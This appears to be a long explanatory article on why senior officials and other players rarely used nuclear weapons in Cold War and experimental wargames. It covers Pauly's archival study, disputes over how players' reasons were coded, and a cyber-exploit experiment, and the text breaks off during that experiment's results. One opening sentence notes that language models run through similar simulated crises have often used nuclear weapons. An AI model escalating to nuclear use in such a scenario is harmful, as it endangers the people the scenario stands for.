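# Human Reluctance to Use Nuclear Weapons in Professional Wargames

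## What is a professional wargame, and what did theory expect players to do?

A wargame is a simulated conflict in which people make decisions and face the consequences inside the game. Armed forces, government departments, research institutes and universities run wargames to train staff, test plans and study how people choose under pressure. Since the 1950s, some of these games have given players nuclear weapons, and the players have included generals, diplomats and White House advisers. In many of the games they did not use the weapons, though in others they did. In *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?*, Pauly (2018) examined declassified American records from the Cold War and found that some officials declined to launch partly because they feared nuclear retaliation, but also because they worried about their reputations or thought conventional weapons would work better. These games have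 drawn new interest because researchers now run language models through similar crises, and in some recent simulations the models have used nuclear weapons often.

In a 2021 article, the political scientists Erik Lin-Greenberg, Reid Pauly and Jacquelyn Schneider defined a wargame by four features: human players, an immersive scenario, rules that constrain the players, and outcomes that follow from the players' choices (reported in Tecott 2022, *Article Review 157*). This definition excludes computer simulations, which have no human players, and surveys, whose respondents answer a question about a crisis but don't face the consequences of their answers. It includes some games that don't involve war, such as those about natural disasters.

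### How a crisis game runs

Pauly's records come from crisis games, also called political-military games, in which teams play governments and make decisions about both diplomacy and force. The economist Thomas Schelling developed the form in the mid-1950s at RAND, a research corporation in California that worked largely for the Air Force. Jones, who had a small part in that work, writes in *On Free-Form Gaming* (1985) that it grew out of dissatisfaction with both the war games of the day, which left out politics, and the political games, which left out armed force.

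The traditional crisis game has three groups, each in its own room. Blue plays the home side, Red plays the adversary, and Control runs the game and rules on outcomes. Some games have only one playing team, and others have three or four. Before play, Control writes a scenario, which Jones advises setting six months to two years ahead so that the crisis is new but the players can still use what they know. Each team gets the scenario, instructions, and a fact book on the forces and agencies that it and its opponent command.

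The game clock then stops while the players argue. Each team ends its session by writing down orders to the agencies under it, public and private messages to other governments, and any action to take if a specified event occurs. Red and Blue usually write at the same time and give their papers to Control.

Control now has to decide what happened, a step that gamers call adjudication. It does this by judgment in a crisis game, whereas a traditional war game can use a formula or a random draw. Control also plays everyone whom no team represents, including allies, subordinate commanders and intelligence services, and decides the weather. It then writes a new situation paper for each team, containing only what that government would plausibly know, and moves the clock forward. A game usually has three or four such cycles, each taking the teams three to four hours and Control another three to four.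 Jones allows that a game can have a single move, but he warns that players may choose differently when they know they will not have to live with the result, which is a serious concern for a study of nuclear decisions. After the last move, the players and Control meet to discuss what each side was thinking.

*The Political Exercise* (Bloomfield, 1961) describes, for example, POLEX II, a game the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran in September 1960 about a revolt against a pro-Western government in an underdeveloped country. A Soviet and an American team of seven people each made four moves over three days without direct contact, then spent the fourth morning on a critique. Both teams kept avoiding the military confrontation that the organisers wanted to study. Between the third and fourth moves, the umpires, known as Control, therefore moved the scenario forward thirty days and presented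 each side with losses it could not accept without at least seriously considering sending in its own forces. The game ended in hostilities. One umpire maintained afterwards that they had accelerated the crisis rather than invented it. He may have been right, but the episode shows that Control can influence what the players seem to choose. Tecott argues more generally that adjudicators work fast, out of sight and with aims of their own, and sometimes push a game in the direction they want.

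Wargames varied in size. SIGMA I-64, a game about Vietnam played in April 1964, had three teams of about fifteen players each and two moves in four days, according to the archive record of the Joint War Games Agency's *SIGMA I-64 Final Report*. Blue played the United States and South Vietnam, Red played North Vietnam and the Viet Cong, and Yellow played communist China, according to the Hoover Institution, which holds the report.

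### Campaign games, experiments and scripted exercises

A military campaign game simulates combat. Players move forces and must express each move in a form that the game's formulae can process. A staff can use such a game to find out whether a brigade would hold a river line. It is poorer evidence of whether a president would authorise a nuclear strike, because the game may have no player who makes that decision. In *The Value of Nuclear Crisis Simulations*, Anderson (2022) argues that the Pentagon runs many wargames but that they are often narrow, and that policymakers seldom pay enough attention to the psychology of deterrence.

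An experimental wargame is one that researchers run many times while varying one or more features, so that they can compare results. Some researchers have used the method to test whether cyber weapons make nuclear use more likely. It addresses a weakness that Jones concedes in the crisis game, which is that players learn from one game to the next, while changing the players makes an exact comparison impossible. With enough runs, and only one thing changed between a treatment group and a control group, the differences between players should even out. The method sacrifices realism, because a feature is easier to isolate in a simple game than in an immersive one.

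According to an account published by GIDS (2021), a German defence institute, a wargame differs from a scripted exercise in that groups with conflicting aims play against each other through unscripted rounds and have to deal with the results of their own earlier decisions. In a scripted exercise, planners fix the main events in advance, which may include nuclear use, and staff officers rehearse the procedures that follow, such as who asks for release, who authenticates the order and who warns the allies. Because the planners decide whether a scripted exercise includes a nuclear strike, its presence or absence is not evidence of the participants' willingness or reluctance to use nuclear weapons.

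### The puzzle of non-use

The nuclear threshold is the point in a conflict when a nuclear weapon is first used. First use means using a nuclear weapon before the opponent does. It is broader than a first strike, which is an attack meant to destroy the opponent's nuclear forces before they can be launched. For example, firing a single nuclear shell at an advancing tank column would be first use but not a first strike. Planners intend tactical nuclear weapons for the battlefield and strategic ones for the enemy's homeland or long-range forces.

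Harry Truman is the only leader who has ordered a nuclear attack in war. Ludvik (2019), in *Article Review 120*, notes that scholars have long puzzled over why no one has done so since, and that they have little evidence because governments closely guard the relevant documents. Fear of mutual destruction does not fully explain this restraint, because nuclear powers have also fought and lost wars against countries that had no nuclear weapons. Wargames attract researchers because their records contain debates among officials about whether to use nuclear weapons, which real archives mostly lack.

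### Who expected nuclear use

The non-use of nuclear weapons is puzzling only if one expects their use. The starkest expectation of use came from John von Neumann, the mathematician who co-wrote the founding book of game theory. *Schelling, von Neumann, and the Event that Didn't Occur* (Field, 2014) reconstructs his argument. Von Neumann saw the Soviet-American standoff as a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by turning on the other, whatever the other does. The table ranks the outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with Blue's ranking first in each pair.

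| | Red waits | Red strikes |
|---|---|---|
| **Blue waits** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Blue strikes** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If Red waits, Blue gets 3 by waiting too and 4 by striking, since the strike may destroy Red's bombers or its will to reply. If Red strikes, Blue gets 1 by waiting and 2 by striking, because its own attack will at least blunt Red's. Striking is better for Blue in both cases, and the same reasoning holds for Red, so both strike and get 2 when they could have had 3. The argument doesn't depend much on who is ahead. Field explains that the stronger side should strike to finish the matter, and the weaker side should strike before it loses what it has.

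Senior American officials took this opinion seriously. The Joint Chiefs of Staff held in 1947 that offence would be the only general means of defence in atomic warfare, and both Truman and Eisenhower seriously considered preventive war. Neither would approve an unprovoked attack, and advocates of attacking first lost the argument again over Berlin in 1961 and Cuba in 1962. Field thinks this history refutes the theory, and that its faulty premise is that players care only about themselves. He points out that people in one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma experiments cooperate at rates well above the zero that the theory implies.

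Eisenhower's own policy rested on a narrower expectation. He was prepared to use nuclear weapons first if the Warsaw Pact attacked Western Europe with conventional forces, or was about to. The same reasoning applies to any side that is losing a conventional war. It has much less to gain by waiting, and a few tactical weapons might stop the advance or frighten the opponent into terms. RAND built this possibility into three experiments on European crises, giving players the option of escalating to a limited war with conventional or tactical nuclear weapons. The expectation has outlived the Cold War. *Measuring Strategic Deterrence* (Ducharme, 2016) repeats a list of scenarios for planners to work on, including one in which China might turn to nuclear weapons to avert a battlefield defeat in the South China Sea.

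The article *Politically Unthinkable* objects that scenarios of this kind, on which war plans and weapons purchases are based, tend to leave out how politically difficult it would be to use nuclear weapons. A crisis game can include some of that difficulty, because a player has to propose the strike aloud and persuade the others.

### Why the nuclear-armed opponent is the less informative case

Deterrence theory starts from the same two players but predicts the opposite outcome, because it assumes that Red can retaliate after any attack. Blue can then no longer get its payoff of 4, because striking a waiting Red would bring Blue's own destruction. Blue's best response to waiting is therefore to wait. Von Neumann and the deterrence theorists disagree mainly about whether a first strike could disarm the opponent, though Field doubts that purely self-interested players could sustain deterrence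 even if it could not. *The restraining effect of nuclear deterrence* (D’Ambruoso, 2023) reports that some analysts no longer think nuclear weapons do much to prevent war between the states that have them.

A nuclear threat looks like a bluff if no sane leader would choose mutual destruction. Schelling's solution, as Hymans, Pauly and colleagues explain in *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* (2023), was the threat that leaves something to chance. In his example, two climbers are chained together at a cliff edge. Neither can credibly threaten to push the other off, but either can dance on the loose gravel until the other gives way. In this account, war comes through an accident or a loss of control. Pauly and Rose McDermott, writing in the same collection, reply that even after an accident a leader still has to choose how to respond. The same applies in wargames, where a team normally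 has to write the order for a nuclear strike, unless Control imposes one.

Deterrence theory predicts that a Blue team will hold back against a nuclear-armed Red. A moral taboo or concern for the country's reputation would also lead Blue to hold back, so the result cannot show which of these was the cause. Most of the fear of retaliation disappears if the opponent has no nuclear weapons, though some remains if it has a nuclear-armed ally. Cold War doctrine held that losing a conventional war would be enough to tempt a side to use nuclear weapons. Restraint in either situation therefore needs some further explanation.

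Ludvik makes the same point about Pauly's set of 26 games, which included both nuclear and non-nuclear opponents. Pauly's appendix gives little detail about the first game, POLEX I, beyond a crisis in Poland. If that crisis resembled the Soviet invasion of Hungary in 1956, when NATO did not intervene, it is not surprising that the players did not use nuclear weapons. A count of games without nuclear use means little without knowing how many gave players a reason to consider it.

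### What one can measure

The simplest measure is whether anybody used a nuclear weapon, but it is crude because it scores a team that fires one warhead and stops the same as a team that fires every warhead it has. An occasional paper from the National Institute for Public Policy, a US think tank (NIPP, 2023), separates refraining from nuclear use during a conventional war from limiting nuclear strikes once a nuclear war is under way. To measure both, a researcher has to record the move on which a team first used a nuclear weapon, what had happened just before, and how many weapons of what kind followed.

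It also matters who crossed the nuclear threshold. A Red team usually consists of people from Blue's own country guessing how an adversary would think, so a Red strike may reflect their beliefs about the adversary more than their own willingness to use nuclear weapons. A retaliatory strike is different evidence from first use. A detonation that Control wrote into the situation paper was not a decision by either team.

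Ducharme, of the U.S. Naval War College, describes a way of measuring the approach to the threshold as well as the crossing. At the end of each move players rate how willing each side is to escalate. The college treats this willingness, which it terms resolve, as a sum of three parts: the stakes, the credible capabilities and the tolerance for risk. Relative resolve is then the challenger's total minus the defender's:

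$$R_{\text{rel}} = (S_c + K_c + T_c) - (S_d + K_d + T_d)$$

where $S$, $K$ and $T$ stand for the three parts and the subscripts for challenger and defender. When the result is well above zero, the challenger can expect to get away with small steps. One player's scale need not match another's, so analysts compare a player's rating of their own side only with the same player's rating of the opponent. Players tend to see the adversary as the more resolute, which could by itself make a team cautious.

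According to the Belfer Center seminar notice *The Elite Taboo Against Using Nuclear Weapons*, Pauly asked whether elites were willing to use nuclear weapons in different scenarios and how they explained themselves. He sorted their explanations into five kinds: fear of retaliation (deterrence), lack of military usefulness (practicality), unwillingness to set a precedent, reputation, and ethics. These explanations can be hard to classify. After EPSILON 72, participants reported that none of them saw any real role for nuclear weapons in the limited fighting they faced, and that nobody could promise them the conflict would not escalate. Pauly coded the passage as deterrence, while Ludvik thinks it is practicality as well. Ludvik finds about a quarter of the coding decisions debatable, though he does not claim they are wrong.

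## What did American officials do in Cold War crisis games?

Pauly studied 26 games played from 1958 to 1972, and players used nuclear weapons in two of them. Both were part of BETA, a series that officials played in the 1960s. In a 2023 podcast interview with the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab, Pauly said he had expected more teams to fire a nuclear weapon just to see what happened, since a wargame kills nobody.

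Whether the result should surprise anyone else depends on who played and what crises they faced. The archives contain only partial information about both.

### How Pauly found the games

Pauly began with files at MIT, where he was a graduate student. Schelling and the political scientist Lincoln Bloomfield had started running crisis games there in the late 1950s and invited people they knew in the national security bureaucracy. The Pentagon became interested and set up its own group, which later became the Joint War Games Agency. Nobody on its staff designed games of this kind, so it brought in Schelling, who ran the earliest ones at Camp David. Pauly then searched presidential archives, surveyed more than 26 games, and kept those he thought gave theories of nuclear non-use a strong test.

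Archives seldom keep a game's records in one folder, because archivists file papers by the office that produced or received them. Pauly told the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab that he had to piece games together from invitations, acceptances and the reports that players wrote afterwards. The most useful document is usually the agency's own report, which describes the scenario and summarises what each team decided in each round. Sometimes a stenographer's transcript of the final critique also survives, and it contains most of the discussion of motives.

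SIGMA I-64, the Vietnam game of April 1964, is one of the better documented cases. The archive holds the Joint War Games Agency's *SIGMA I-64 Memorandum to Planning Group Members May 19, 1964* (1964), the critique, and the invitation to national security adviser McGeorge Bundy with his acceptance. The agency's *SIGMA I-64 Game Outline* contains the opening scenarios and the fact book that the players received.

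Ludvik, citing Pauly's appendix, notes that officials who review wargame files for declassification withhold real data, such as weapon capabilities. They release the players' decisions and arguments because the crises were fictional, so researchers can read them.

The transcripts don't name the speakers, which is a serious gap. Even if a list of participants survives, nobody can tell whether a cabinet officer or a colonel made a given remark. Pauly also found evidence that a team's move may not reflect the view of the whole team. Walt Rostow, later Lyndon Johnson's national security adviser, once played on a Blue team at MIT, and a research assistant noted in the file that Rostow effectively *was* the Blue team, because nobody else had much chance to speak. Without the note, a reader would take that team's moves for group decisions, and Pauly suspects that other files lack such a note where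 one was needed.

### Who the players were

Pauly calls his players strategic elites, meaning people like those who would advise a president on whether to use nuclear weapons. The description fits the Pentagon games well. According to *The Wargames That Prophesized America's Defeat in Vietnam* (Schneider and Ganz, 2024), the SIGMA players included Bundy, Joint Chiefs of Staff chairman Earle Wheeler, and Air Force General Curtis LeMay.

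Many of the senior players in the MIT games were not government officials. Barringer and Whaley (1965), in *A Survey Study of the M.I.T. Political-Military Gaming Experience*, counted 148 people who had taken senior parts in the nine games that MIT had run since 1958. Of these, 69 worked for the government: 38 for the Defense Department and the services, 18 for the State Department, 12 for agencies such as the CIA, and one on the president's staff. Another 57 were academics or students, and the remaining 22 came from private life, including foundation officials, a lawyer and a clergyman. Barringer and Whaley classed only 53 of the 148 as doing policy or staff work, and the other 95 as researchers or teachers.

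Pauly's set includes at least POLEX I and DETEX from this MIT series, so some of his evidence comes from experts whom officials might have consulted, not from officials themselves. Bloomfield's centre invited 60 of these experts for their knowledge of a region and 59 for their knowledge of weapons. Most of the experts (122) played only once, so few had learned from earlier games how the exercise tended to go. Pauly found his players as a whole more cautious than students who played similar games.

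### How one game went nuclear

Pauly described one game from the BETA series move by move to the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab, his fullest account of any single game. In it, the Soviet Union seizes West Berlin. Blue, playing NATO, has to decide whether to fight its way across East Germany to retake the city, and chooses to fight, using only conventional forces.

The attack stalls with a couple of divisions stuck on the way. Blue is the first to use nuclear weapons, firing tactical ones to keep the advance towards Berlin moving. Red responds with its own, and the two sides keep exchanging tactical nuclear strikes.

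Blue next fires nuclear weapons from submarines in the Atlantic. Its players think of these submarines as part of the forces for the European battle because the war plans assign them to it, but Control sees the weapons as coming from outside the theatre of war. Long before anyone used a nuclear weapon, Red had told Control in a paper that if Blue ever used nuclear weapons from outside the theatre, Red would launch a counterforce attack on the continental United States, aimed at its nuclear forces.

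Control rules that Blue has met the condition and carries out the old order. Blue retaliates, and the game ends in global thermonuclear war.

The players protested at the critique. Red's members said that the contingency order had been a bluff, and that Control should have let them reconsider before it started a strategic war in their name. Pauly is inclined to believe them, though he adds that this is easy to claim afterwards.

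Blue's opening tactical strike is the game's clearest evidence of willingness to use nuclear weapons. A team of Americans, losing a conventional battle that they had chosen to fight, used nuclear weapons first against an opponent who could answer with its own. NATO's war plans provided for such a strike. Red's tactical reply shows only that a team will retaliate. The strategic war is the weakest evidence, since neither team chose it at the moment it began. Red had written the order under different circumstances, Blue did not know that it was close to triggering that order, and an umpire decided what "outside the theatre" meant. Complaints about umpires were common at the time. When Barringer and Whaley asked MIT players what had been unrealistic about their games, 38 of the 74 who answered named the way Control had steered them.

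Blue used nuclear weapons in BETA even though it knew the Soviet team could retaliate. The danger of retaliation may help to explain restraint in the 24 games without nuclear use, but it was not enough to deter Blue in BETA.

### Did the other games give players a reason to go nuclear?

Ludvik's first complaint about Pauly's study is that readers cannot tell whether the games really tested restraint. The article doesn't describe the scenarios, and the online appendix describes most of them in only a few words. Ludvik therefore suspects that POLEX I was not a real test.

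The MIT survey contains some of the missing detail. Barringer and Whaley wanted to know whether playing in a game narrowed people's thinking, so they asked respondents fourteen questions about imaginary events. They took each event from one of the first eight MIT games and, in their appendix, marked the answer that matched what had happened in play.

One event is a Polish crisis, almost certainly the one in POLEX I. Władysław Gomułka, the leader of the Polish Communist Party, dies, and the party's nationalist and Stalinist wings take up arms against each other. In the game, American policy did not aim to draw Poland out of the Soviet bloc. All six respondents who had played it thought such a crisis was unlikely to bring a direct clash between the Soviet Union and the United States. Ludvik's suspicion therefore looks right, because Blue had nothing to gain from using a nuclear weapon there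 if it was not trying to win Poland.

Another MIT game concerned a civil war in Angola between Portuguese settlers and nationalists, also an unlikely setting for an American nuclear strike. But some games came much closer to a situation in which one might occur. In one, an armed revolt against the Shah of Iran led to direct military intervention by both American and Soviet forces. This appears to be POLEX II, in which the umpires had to push the teams towards a confrontation that both kept avoiding. All eight respondents who had played the Iranian game thought intervention by both powers would be unlikely in reality, even though it had happened in the game. In another game, North Vietnam invaded the South, the South counterattacked successfully, China intervened, and the United States and China ended up in a major military confrontation. Of the 71 people who answered the question about that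 outcome, 63 thought it likely.

The MIT series mixed crises in which nuclear use was hardly conceivable with the kinds of crises that worried Cold War strategists. Pauly meant to count only games that were strong tests of non-use, but he seems to have included at least one weak test. The count of two uses in 26 games therefore understates how often players used nuclear weapons when they had a serious reason to consider it. It is hard to say by how much without going back to the original reports game by game, which Ludvik urges other scholars to do.

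### The five explanations

Pauly drew his five explanations for restraint from the existing literature. They differ in what they suppose a player takes into account. Imagine a team that compares a nuclear strike with its best other option, and strikes only if

$$M - pL - P - R - E > 0$$

Here $M$ is what the strike would gain beyond the best conventional alternative, $p$ is the chance that the opponent retaliates, and $L$ is the loss if it does. $P$ is the harm from setting a precedent that frees others to use nuclear weapons later, $R$ is the damage to one's reputation, and $E$ is the weight of any moral objection. According to the deterrence explanation, players hold back because $pL$ is large. According to the practicality explanation, they hold back because $M$ is small or negative, so they would have little or nothing to gain from a strike even if all the other terms were zero. The other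 three explanations each rest on one of $P$, $R$ and $E$.

Someone who holds a taboo in the strict sense regards nuclear use as forbidden. They don't weigh moral objections against military gain, or they are uncomfortable that anyone does. This matters when deciding what would count as evidence of a taboo.

The political scientist Nina Tannenwald, whose 2007 book argued that a nuclear taboo exists, had the idea of looking for "taboo talk". Pauly extended the idea to all five explanations. According to Ludvik, Pauly noted which kinds of talk appeared in each game's records, and a game could have more than one kind.

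| Explanation | What players said they wanted to avoid, or did not see | Games in which it appeared | Games in which it appeared alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | Retaliation or escalation | 12 | 5 |
| Practicality | No military use for the weapon | 9 | 1 |
| Reputation | Being known for nuclear use | 8 | 0 |
| Ethics | Doing something wrong | 3 | 0 |
| Precedent | Making later use easier | 1 | 0 |

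Ludvik counts three games for ethics when he summarises Pauly's tables, but his conclusion mentions only two references to ethics, and he doesn't explain the difference. Ethics comes far behind the three leading explanations either way, so the discrepancy doesn't affect the argument.

Ludvik is mainly interested in the last column. Pauly wrote that any of the five reasons may operate independently or in combination. If so, each might be sufficient to prevent nuclear use without being necessary. To show that a reason is sufficient, one would look for games where players gave only that reason and still did not use nuclear weapons. This happened with deterrence in five games and with practicality in one, SIGMA I-64. Reputation, ethics and precedent always appeared with other reasons, so they may only ever supplement them.

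Some teams that mentioned only retaliation did not fire, but this is weak evidence that deterrence was sufficient, because the BETA team faced the same danger and did fire. Players may also leave their main reason out of a critique.

The table does not account for restraint in every game. If each figure is a number of games, the five figures add up to 33 mentions of a reason. Six of these come from games where only one reason appeared. The other 27 come from games with at least two reasons each, so there were at most 13 such games. At most 19 of the 26 games therefore contain any reason that Pauly could classify, and at least five of the 24 games without nuclear use contain none. Some of the records may be incomplete, some of the remarks may have been too vague to classify, and in some crises the question of nuclear use may never have come up.

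Players raised ethics in three of the 26 games, but they may not have given reasons in every game. They gave a single reason in six games and more than one in all eight games where they mentioned reputation, so they gave some reason in at least 14. Ethics therefore came up in roughly a tenth to a fifth of the games in which players explained themselves, which is still uncommon.

### How firm are the codings?

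Ludvik finds a quarter of the codings debatable and discusses two of them in detail. They come from two of the most interesting games in the set, and in both cases the doubt is about practicality.

DETEX was a series of three MIT games, with 18, 21 and 23 players. Project Michelson, a research programme on deterrence at the Naval Ordnance Test Station in China Lake, California, funded the work. *DETEX* (Bloomfield 1965) describes the games as a study of naval weapons systems during crises. The organisers had designed the game to make small tactical nuclear weapons as attractive and as safe to use as possible, which raised $M$ and lowered $p$ in the inequality above. According to the report quoted in Pauly's appendix, the American players still never saw how nuclear bombing could "effectively deter further attack".

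Pauly coded this passage as ambiguous, but Ludvik argues that it could count as practicality, and he seems to be right. Although the passage contains the word "deter", the players were judging that the bombs would not stop the enemy, not describing their own fear of retaliation. Of the games in Pauly's set, DETEX also comes closest to being a deliberate test of whether deterrence explains why players avoid nuclear weapons. Its designers reduced the danger of using them, and the players still declined. However, the players may not have believed that retaliation was unlikely just because it was written into the scenario.

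The other example is the passage from EPSILON 72 that Pauly counted as deterrence. The players doubted nuclear use both because of the risk of escalation and because of its "ultimate utility", by which they meant whether a war that did escalate would leave the United States with any political objective worth having. This is a good reason to accept Ludvik's view that the passage belongs under practicality too. The players were also unsure whether political leaders would be willing to use nuclear weapons even in a larger engagement. That reason fits none of the five explanations very well. It is a guess by advisers about what their superiors would refuse to do, and it could rule out an option for reasons that the advisers didn't share or didn't know.

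If Pauly recoded the two passages as Ludvik suggests, practicality would rise from nine games to eleven, close to deterrence at twelve, provided neither game already counted under practicality because of another passage. The claim that fear of retaliation mattered most is therefore less secure than the claim that fear of retaliation, doubts about usefulness and worries about reputation all mattered more than ethics. Ethics would catch up only if most of the debatable passages contained moral objections that Pauly missed, and neither of Ludvik's examples does.

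### Vietnam, where the opponent could not retaliate

SIGMA I-64 is the only game where practicality appears alone. North Vietnam had no nuclear weapons, but its allies gave Blue reason to worry about a wider war. The game was part of the SIGMA series, which the Pentagon played between 1962 and 1967. Schneider and Ganz estimate that designing and running each game in the series took almost a thousand hours.

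In each game, Blue bombed North Vietnam, and to some extent Laos and Cambodia, hoping to destroy important targets and break the enemy's morale. Red waited out the bombing, and in the 1962 game the Red team explained that it meant to win even if that took years, while Blue seemed to be trying not to lose. In 1964 the game's director concluded that North Vietnam could probably absorb any damage South Vietnam could inflict through air attacks and commando raids and still keep up its pressure on the South. In 1966, when large numbers of American forces were already fighting in Vietnam, Blue and Control were still arguing over whether and how bombing could bring the North to negotiate a truce.

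John McCone, the director of the CIA, and George Ball, the under secretary of state, both recorded that the games had lowered their confidence in bombing. Ball later asked the secretary of state why the government was considering an air campaign that a recent game had shown to be ineffective. LeMay and Bundy dismissed the games as biased.

Blue was thus failing in a limited war against an opponent without nuclear weapons, the situation in which Cold War doctrine expected the temptation to use them to be strongest. Pauly found that players rejected nuclear weapons as impractical. That explanation often means that U.S. conventional forces were strong enough to make nuclear weapons unnecessary, but in the SIGMA games those forces were not achieving their purpose. The players more likely thought that a nuclear weapon would work no better against an enemy who could absorb punishment and whose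 fighters were scattered through the country Blue was trying to save. Both beliefs count as practicality in the scheme, but a player who believes that conventional weapons are sufficient may change their mind when those weapons fail, as the BETA team did on the road to Berlin, whereas a player who believes that nuclear weapons are useless against this enemy will not.

During the critique of a Vietnam game, a player suggested using a single nuclear weapon, arguing that the Japanese had needed a reason to quit in 1945 and the Vietnamese might need one too. The stenographer noted that the room laughed. Pauly described the episode to the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab. He suspects that the player was LeMay, who took part in games around that time, but the transcript is anonymous.

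### Taboo or prudence?

Ludvik concludes from the counts that American decision-makers did not have an entrenched moral norm against nuclear use, because they would have referred to it often in their private discussions if they had. He sees the study as further evidence against a strong taboo and for the view that leaders refrain from using nuclear weapons because they expect bad consequences.

Pauly has been more cautious about the role of morality. His early presentation of this research at the Belfer Center had "elite taboo" in its title, but the summary of the published article leaves morality out. Still, in his interview with the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab, he did not accept that players' silence about ethics meant they had no ethical feelings. He reasoned that people trying to persuade a hard-nosed audience in the basement of the Pentagon tend to remove moral language from what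 they say. A player who thinks nuclear use is reprehensible will look for an argument that it is unnecessary, because that is the argument likely to win, and would then appear under practicality in Pauly's tables.

*Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021), a history of RAND's games in the 1950s, supports this by analogy. Many people at RAND had fled the Second World War or lived through it, and few treated nuclear war lightly. They almost never used moral language in their discussions, but they still made moral judgements when they played.

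The transcripts cannot test this defence, because players who kept a moral objection to themselves would leave the same transcript as players who had none. Officials also sometimes raised moral questions openly. The final report of SIGMA I-64, written by Pentagon staff and quoted by Schneider and Ganz, refers to moral and legal questions about fighting an undeclared war. That makes it harder to argue that officials could not use the word "moral" at the Pentagon, although it may have been more awkward to use about a weapon at the centre of American strategy.

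Part of Pauly's explanation can be checked against his own material. If players avoided moral language because of the Pentagon audience, they should have used it more freely at MIT, where a large share of the players were academics and the games took place at a country house. Comparing the ethics codings in the two sets of games would help test this. Two or three codings are too few to settle the matter, but if all of them came from the Pentagon, the explanation would be doubtful.

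Taboo and prudence are hardest to tell apart in players' concerns about reputation, which came up in eight games. Pauly gives two forms of this concern. Some players did not want the United States to be known as the country that turned to nuclear weapons, and others did not want to be known as the person who had brought up the option. Both concerns are prudent because the player is worried about consequences, but those consequences exist only because other people would condemn the act. If allied governments and colleagues would condemn it because they think nuclear use is wrong, then a player who cares only about their own standing is still responding to a moral norm, even without holding it. Ludvik counts reputation as a concern about consequences, which correctly describes the player's motive but doesn't rule out the influence of a taboo.

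The player who did not want to raise the option also shows why counting explanations can miss a taboo. Where a norm is strong, people don't explain why they reject a proposal, because nobody makes it. The laughter that met the suggestion of a single bomb on Vietnam suggests something similar, since nobody is reported to have answered with an argument about retaliation or targets. But the others may have found the comparison with Japan absurd on military grounds, or may have been used to hearing this sort of thing from this man. Either way, a table of stated reasons would not record that the player found himself alone.

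DETEX comes closest to showing whether players avoided nuclear weapons out of moral aversion or practical judgment, but it doesn't settle the question. Its designers weakened the prudential case against using small nuclear weapons, and the players still found a practical objection. Players with an unspoken moral aversion would have looked for such an objection, but players who had simply thought about what the bombs would do might also have reached it. Telling these explanations apart would require running the game again with a weapon that plainly works and seeing whether the players found a new reason not to use it. The MIT games never allowed such a comparison. Their players told Barringer and Whaley that it would take a standard scenario, a standard role for Control, and many replays of the same problem.

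## What have controlled wargame experiments found?

Experimental wargames allow the comparison that the MIT games did not. Researchers give many teams the same scenario but change a single feature for a randomly chosen group of teams.

*Experimental Wargaming with SIGNAL* (Letchford, Epifanovskaya and colleagues, 2022) adds further conditions. Researchers must be able to rerun the game in exactly the same form. The record of players' actions should depend as little as possible on a note-taker's interpretation. Nothing in the game should hint at the answer the researchers expect, which rules out umpires pushing two cautious teams towards war, as they did in POLEX II.

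The number of teams limits what researchers can learn. If a share $\hat p_T$ of the teams with the changed scenario do something, and a share $\hat p_C$ of the control teams do it, the estimated effect is $\hat p_T - \hat p_C$, and its standard error is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{\hat p_T(1-\hat p_T)}{n_T} + \frac{\hat p_C(1-\hat p_C)}{n_C}}$$

where $n_T$ and $n_C$ are the numbers of teams. Suppose there are thirty teams in each group and about a third of them raise their nuclear alert. The standard error is then about 12 percentage points, and researchers usually want a difference of about twice the standard error before they rule out chance. They therefore need a game short and simple enough to run dozens of times.

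### A crisis with a cyber weapon

Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) ran such a game with 580 players in 115 teams. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* examines how people would behave in a crisis if one side could hack the other's nuclear command system. Most scholars of the subject had predicted that this would make nuclear war more likely, but nobody had a set of real cases to test the prediction against.

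The game took about three hours. Each team of four to six people played the cabinet of a country called Our State and assigned its own roles, such as head of state and defence minister. Its rival, Other State, had equal forces, including nuclear weapons on land, at sea and in the air. In the first scenario, Other State stirs up a revolt in the Gray Region, a semi-autonomous part of Our State where many people share Other State's ethnicity. It then declares the region its own and threatens to defend it by any means, including nuclear ones. In the second scenario, Other State invades and mobilises its nuclear forces, and the players learn that it is considering a pre-emptive nuclear strike.

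For each scenario, the team wrote a response plan that described its strategy, the actions it chose from a list of sixteen, and how it wanted the crisis to end. The players then answered a survey individually. No team had an opponent, and no Control ruled on what its plan achieved. Every team got the same second scenario, whatever it had done in the first.

Only two handouts differed between teams. Players learned from one whether Our State had a cyber exploit, a way into Other State's nuclear command system that would probably stop Other State from launching. They learned from the other whether Our State had a vulnerability, meaning that Other State had the same kind of access to Our State's system. A random draw gave each team an exploit, a vulnerability, both or neither. The handouts described both in nearly identical wording, with the same doubt about how long an attack would work.

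Schneider and colleagues made the exploit more powerful than any a state would probably have in reality, reasoning that if it did not change what players did, a weaker one would not either. The results for teams with an exploit are therefore closer to a worst case than to a forecast.

The experiments tested three hypotheses. If fear of losing control of their weapons makes leaders strike early, teams with a vulnerability should use nuclear weapons most. If uncertainty makes leaders cautious, those teams should use them least. If misplaced confidence is the danger, teams with an exploit should be the most aggressive.

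### What the teams did

In the first scenario, no team used nuclear weapons. Most relied on diplomacy and sanctions while they mobilised and fortified, and a third of teams put their nuclear forces on alert. In the second, 85 percent chose air attacks and 78 percent attacks at sea, but only 37 percent invaded in return. The share that put nuclear forces on alert rose to 81 percent. Nine percent used nuclear weapons, and all of them had an exploit.

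| Condition | Raised nuclear alert, scenario 1 | Used nuclear weapons, scenario 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 41% | 21% |
| Exploit and vulnerability | 38% | 11% |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | 0% |

Only about nine or ten teams, 9 percent of the total, used nuclear weapons. If the exploit made no difference, and the four groups were about the same size, each of these teams would have had an even chance of holding an exploit. The chance that nine such teams would all hold one is then $1/2^9$, or about one in five hundred, so the link between exploits and nuclear use is hard to explain by luck. The gap between 21 and 11 percent is about three teams and could easily be luck, as could the difference in alerts in the first scenario, which is roughly seven teams out of 115.

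Fear of being disarmed did not lead teams to strike first. In their written plans, no teams cited fear about a vulnerability as a reason for using nuclear weapons. Among players who had a vulnerability and no exploit, 60 percent in the first scenario and 48 percent in the second believed that the vulnerability had made them more restrained about nuclear use. Some explained that they doubted their own weapons would launch, which gave them a reason not to start a nuclear exchange.

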